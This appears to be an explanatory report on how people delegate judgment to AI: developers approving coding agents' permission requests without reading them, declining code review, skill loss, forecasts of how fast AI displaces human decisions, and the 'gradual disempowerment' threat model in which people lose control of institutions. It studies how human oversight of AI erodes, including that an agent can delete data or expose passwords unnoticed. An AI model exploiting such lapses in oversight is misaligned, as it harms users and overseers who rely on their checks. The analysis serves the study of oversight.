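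In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, as the research on complacency would predict. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and Wu and colleagues had to discard 380 of their 583 responses, mostly because people had answered too quickly. The results suggest that people commonly approve requests without reading them, but they are weaker evidence of exactly how common this is.

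### Who checks the code

AI's share of newly written code has grown quickly. Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to public projects on GitHub. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, they estimated that AI wrote about 5% of new Python functions contributed by US programmers in 2022 and nearly 30% by the end of 2024. Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code in October 2024 and well over 30% the following April. Both sets of figures end before agents became common, so current shares are probably much higher.

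Google's first figure counted code that engineers had reviewed and accepted, but a review can be anything from a line-by-line check to a glance. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, while 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests to check it, and 20% kept or audited a log of the agent's actions.

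Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about permissions. About 61% of them often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This leaves a gap in their oversight, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code.

Salerno and colleagues also cite some evidence from actual behaviour, in research on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Teams accepted changes faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, when AI had written part of them than when only people had. The changes written partly by AI may have been simpler, which might explain some of the difference. But developers now face a problem of volume similar to that of the demand planners, who had millions of forecasts and checked a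 small share of them.

### Use rises while trust does not

Developers are using AI more but trusting it less. In the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 70% in 2023 to 84% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who trusted the accuracy of the tools' output fell from 42% to 33%, and by 2025 more developers distrusted it than trusted it. The share using AI agents rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, according to figures cited by Wu and colleagues.

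People do not always check AI output that they doubt. Sonar reported in early 2026 that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells software for checking code, so it benefits if developers worry about this, but the 48% figure is close to what Wu and colleagues found independently.

The Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by mid-2023 and 34% by early 2025. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed at about half. These surveys of concern don't directly measure trust in AI's answers, since a person can worry about AI's effect on jobs and still believe what a chatbot tells them.

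One likely reason for the mismatch is that the mix of survey respondents has changed. Enthusiasts adopted AI first, and each later group of users was probably more sceptical, so average trust could fall even if no individual came to trust AI less. A tool that is often wrong can also be worth using if its mistakes are easy to find. Some people use AI because their workplace expects it. Gallup found that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported it were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently, although teams keen on AI may also attract supportive managers.

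### What people can still do without it

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight suspected growths on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could see how the same doctors performed unaided.

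In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

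But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had managed alone before it arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that these systems raise detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' own detection may have worsened enough to cancel out the AI's help.

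Three months is also very little time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, and airline pilots kept much of their hand-flying ability for years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. If so, their performance might recover quickly without it, but the study did not test that.

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, working with Anthropic, asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. They reported that the AI group was not significantly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did much better than those who handed over the work. But participants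 chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who wanted explanations may have been keener to learn.

A 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues found something similar among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with ordinary access to a chatbot did 48% better than the control group on mathematics practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm. Both experiments were short, and they measured failure to learn a skill rather than loss of an old one. Failure to learn may still be the more important effect over decades, as people who learned the work before AI retire.

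People may not notice how delegating to AI affects their own skills. In the survey for Anthropic's June report, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were as likely to say so as anyone else. Anthropic points out that these answers do not rule out skill loss. De Jong describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance but left them overconfident about their accuracy. De Jong also cites a study that tracked chess players who could get feedback from AI. Whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it.

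### Ratchet, oscillation or stall?

The share of workers using AI has risen at every date in Gallup's table. It is not yet clear whether use will keep its gains or rise and fall over time, because the surveys have not yet covered a serious failure that made many workers stop using AI.

The shift away from manually approving agents' steps seems harder to reverse, because habit, the number of requests and now the default setting all discourage manual review. An employer can easily switch manual approval back on for all its staff, but the developers would then face the same stream of requests that many of them had stopped reading.

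Delegation of decisions about what an agent should do could stall. Users still make most of these decisions and reject many plans, much as demand planners kept changing forecasts for decades. But the division of decisions between users and agents has been measured only once, and agents are improving quickly, so it may look quite different in a few years. The ups and downs in Anthropic's chat data are weak evidence of an oscillation because so much work has moved to other products. One before-and-after study and a few short experiments are too little evidence to suggest how people's unaided skill changes over time.

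Four years would have been too short a time to judge how reliance on several of the older systems would change. Fannie Mae's software was still spreading quickly after four years, and portfolio insurance grew for longer than ChatGPT has existed before the crash of 1987 drove its customers away.

General-purpose AI also changes faster than the systems in those histories did. Lenders used the same basic kind of scorecard for decades, while Claude Code's users had several new models within a year. When users reject less of the output, it is therefore harder to tell whether they are checking less or the output has improved.

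## Arguments about how fast AI could displace human judgment

Forecasts of when AI will take over most human decisions range from a few years to several decades. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly workplaces will change rather than how capable AI will become. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests that many people who worry little about AI expect very capable systems soon but think those systems will transform the world slowly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while fellow forecaster Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

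### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people to adopt those products, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. For example, electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

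Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test. The health software company Epic sold a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the program's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis.

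The two-pilot cockpit fits this argument well. European regulators postponed their decision on whether to let one pilot fly alone during cruise because nobody could show it was safe enough. Demand planners illustrate the difference between having a product and using it, since they bought forecasting software and then changed most of its forecasts.

But software does not always spread slowly where decisions are important. After a long delay, it gained a foothold in US mortgage lending and mammography, then spread through both in less than nine years. The histories are evidence of a delay between invention and adoption, but they give less reason to think that adoption stays slow after it begins. General-purpose AI may already be past the slow early stage in some jobs, since 16% of US employees used it daily by August 2026.

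### The case for years

People who expect faster change point out that AI needs little new equipment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Mortgage lending is a partial precedent. Freddie Mac's software accepted far more applications after updates, without lenders having to install a new system, but getting the software running initially had been slow and costly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each one may have to work out for itself how to use AI.

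A second argument is that one AI system can do many kinds of work, which none of the earlier systems could. An airline couldn't use its autopilot to forecast sales, but a company that already pays for a chatbot to draft letters can try it on insurance claims the same afternoon. This could shorten the long wait before adoption begins. The system would still need approval in each field, because a good record in translation is very little evidence that it can fly a plane.

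The third argument is that anyone who is slow to automate loses out to competitors. Stock trading is a clear precedent, but courts and government weather services have no such rivals, and their judges and forecasters kept changing the machine's output. Companies can also lose by moving too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, a self-driving car company known for caution, with Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which took more risks. Waymo became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit.

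### Faster research at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many test results, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

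The estimated speed-up depends on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some support from outside the company, as it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April.

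In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimated how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently its design uses that power. Suppose each used to contribute half of every year's progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, it still contributes 0.5 years' worth of progress per year, so efficiency must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before, for the total to reach 2.

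Finding more efficient designs takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which both matter equally and output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output would take nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because discoveries get harder to make. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, however, the same calculation gives about 3 times.

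These figures show that one company, Anthropic, has quickly handed over a great deal of its own work, but under unusually favourable conditions. Its staff build the tools they use, most failed experiments waste only time and computing power, and no regulator has to approve each one. The figures do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's effects would be slow even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast.

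### Choosing experiments

Researchers also need judgment to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the model's job under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

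A model counted as twice as efficient as an expert if it needed half as much computing time to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

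The improvement in the models' final scores did not accelerate in the same way. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, so models recently improved much faster at reaching a good result quickly than at reaching a better one. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new idea, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The strongest experts were better at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

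The tasks also came with a quick, clear score, which many real decisions lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half or slightly more, although four tasks are too few to be sure. Anthropic tested judgments that are harder to check by asking which of two safety research proposals was better. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time and models about 60%. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the chosen research would have succeeded.

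The history of weather forecasting is a reason to doubt that such tests show how soon AI will displace human judgment. Forecasters lost most of their advantage over automated temperature forecasts in the 1970s and were still editing forecasts more than forty years later. But they worked for a government agency, and a company whose rivals can get similar judgment for a thirtieth of the cost has a much stronger reason to change.

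### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues focus more on where a long series of handovers leads than on the speed of any one. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

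If AI became cheaper or better than people at most jobs, firms would have good reason to use it, and those that refused would lose business to those that adopted it. People and their employers would expect more automation and invest less in human skills, which would make it easier to hand more work to AI. Workers would earn a smaller share of income, and their strikes and purchases would matter less. A government that got most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less need to listen to its citizens.

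Each change also weakens the institutions that might have corrected the others. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, removing obstacles to further automation. Eventually people may lack the resources to change course, even if nobody planned this and no AI system tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction or something similarly bad.

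Several of these steps have precedents in the histories. Portfolio insurance made sense for each fund but helped deepen a crash when many funds sold at once. Mortgage lenders let their manual underwriting skills decline. Approval by Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software became one factor in which loans got legal protection.

Handovers to automated systems can also stall or reverse. Investors dropped portfolio insurance, Virginia's judges gradually paid less attention to a risk score, and airlines still need two pilots.

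There is no precedent for institutions no longer needing people. Kulveit and colleagues note that US workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, a period that includes every handover in these histories. Cotra (2026) points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* that the output of any major sector, such as farming, would still fall to zero if people vanished from it. We therefore cannot tell from the histories whether governments would neglect people they no longer needed, but the histories do show that automation is still a long way from making people unnecessary.

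*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose power assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption. But AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, which might not keep supporting it if the institutions around them deteriorated. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that in their milder scenario the economy booms and nothing collapses, though people's influence shrinks.

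Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to shift to specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines. They think businesses will want this because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. The early figures for coding agents fit their view, since users still made most of the decisions about what to do. Their argument is weaker if AI also becomes better at supervising. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a gradual change need not resemble earlier ones, and Kulveit and colleagues also believe this.

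### Could people take the work back?

Whether people can take decisions back from an automated system depends on what they can fall back on. Pilots can land by hand, and funds that gave up portfolio insurance could buy options instead. Mortgage lenders had a weaker fallback because they didn't have enough manual underwriters.

General-purpose AI could further weaken people's ability to take over when automation fails. Suppose 20 employees with AI do work that used to take 100. If the AI fails, they can handle at most a fifth of the cases, and only if they still know how to do the work without it. Newcomers who learned the job with AI may never have done it alone. A single company could hire staff from rivals that still work without AI, but if the whole industry has automated, there are no such rivals to hire from. If neighbouring professions use the same AI, they may be short of skilled people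 at the same time.

Replacing one AI system with another is easier than switching between some older automated systems was. Several companies sell models that can do similar work, whereas Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae at first refused to accept each other's software. A general model might also stand in for a specialised program that has failed. General-purpose AI may therefore make it easier to abandon a particular system but harder to return to human judgment. Models trained on similar data could well share errors, and switching between them would not help much with those.

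### A conditional estimate

The takeover times calculated earlier give a rough estimate of how long it might take for half of all cases to follow AI's output unchanged. The estimate applies only to work that AI does take over, and it assumes that AI spreads about as fast as the earlier systems did.

For fast, high-volume decisions, such as approving small refunds, the estimate assumes that AI already handles 10% and that people change 5% of its decisions, as the planners at the European grocer did. For standardised decisions whose results are resold, such as approving loans that a lender sells to investors, it assumes that AI will take two years to reach 10%, about as long as Fannie Mae's software took after its release. It also assumes that people decide 17% of the cases AI handles in this second group, the share that Freddie Mac's 2002 software left to them in one test.

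The third kind of decision, such as sentencing, is made rarely and carries heavy blame. The estimate allows five years to reach 10%, roughly as long as mammogram software took after its approval. The takeover time could be anywhere from 7.5 years, as with mammograms, to 34 years, as with pilots' exposure to flight computers. Virginia's judges rejected 56% of the score's recommendations to keep someone out of jail or prison. The last row shows what happens if people reject only 30%.

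| Kind of judgment | Years until AI handles 10% | Takeover time | Share people change or decide | Years from now until half of cases follow AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and high-volume | 0 | 5.2–8.7 years | 5% | 3–5 |
| Standardised and resold | 2 | 5.2–8.7 years | 17% | 5–7 |
| Rare and blame-laden | 5 | 7.5–34 years | 56% | Never |
| Rare and blame-laden, with fewer overrides | 5 | 7.5–34 years | 30% | 10–29 |

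The third row never reaches half, however quickly courts adopt AI, because judges would follow it in only 44% of cases even if courts used it in every one. If the law removed people's final say, as Kentucky did for some low-level arrests, the row would reach half in 9 to 22 years.

The estimate in the first row depends heavily on AI's current share of fast decisions. If that share is only 1%, the estimate rises from 3–5 years to 6–9. If AI spreads twice as fast as the earlier systems, the estimates fall to 1–2 years for fast decisions and 4–5 for standardised ones. A ceiling on adoption would lengthen the estimates. Fannie Mae's software levelled off at about 60% of its loans, and with people deciding 17% of those, just under half of all cases would follow the machine. If people keep the difficult cases, the half decided by machines may also involve much less than half of the judgment.

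### Rules that keep people involved

Governments can try to slow or limit these changes. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject its output and stop it. This duty was postponed and will not apply to uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet measure its effect.

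Existing cases show that having a person make the final decision does not guarantee much scrutiny. Judges in Virginia often rejected recommendations based on risk scores, but German banks almost always acted on a low credit score, and Claude Code's users approved nearly every permission request. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a person must approve every action, either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins.

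Reviewers who change an AI's decisions can make the results worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. A hurried reviewer checks them all and corrects 40 errors, but wrongly changes 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions. That adds 98 new errors, bringing the total to 258. Now suppose the reviewer checks only the 1,000 most doubtful cases, which contain 100 of the errors. With more time for each case, the reviewer corrects 60 errors and wrongly changes 9 correct decisions, leaving 149 errors.

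Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer audits, monitoring, automatic limits and actions that people can undo. Stock exchanges already use such controls, but they catch only problems that someone has anticipated.

A legal duty is also easier to enforce if inspectors can check it. They can count the pilots in a cockpit, but it is much harder to tell whether a reviewer is paying attention. A company could give a reviewer full authority to reject the AI's decisions but only 20 seconds to consider each one. Regulators could test reviewers by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many they catch.
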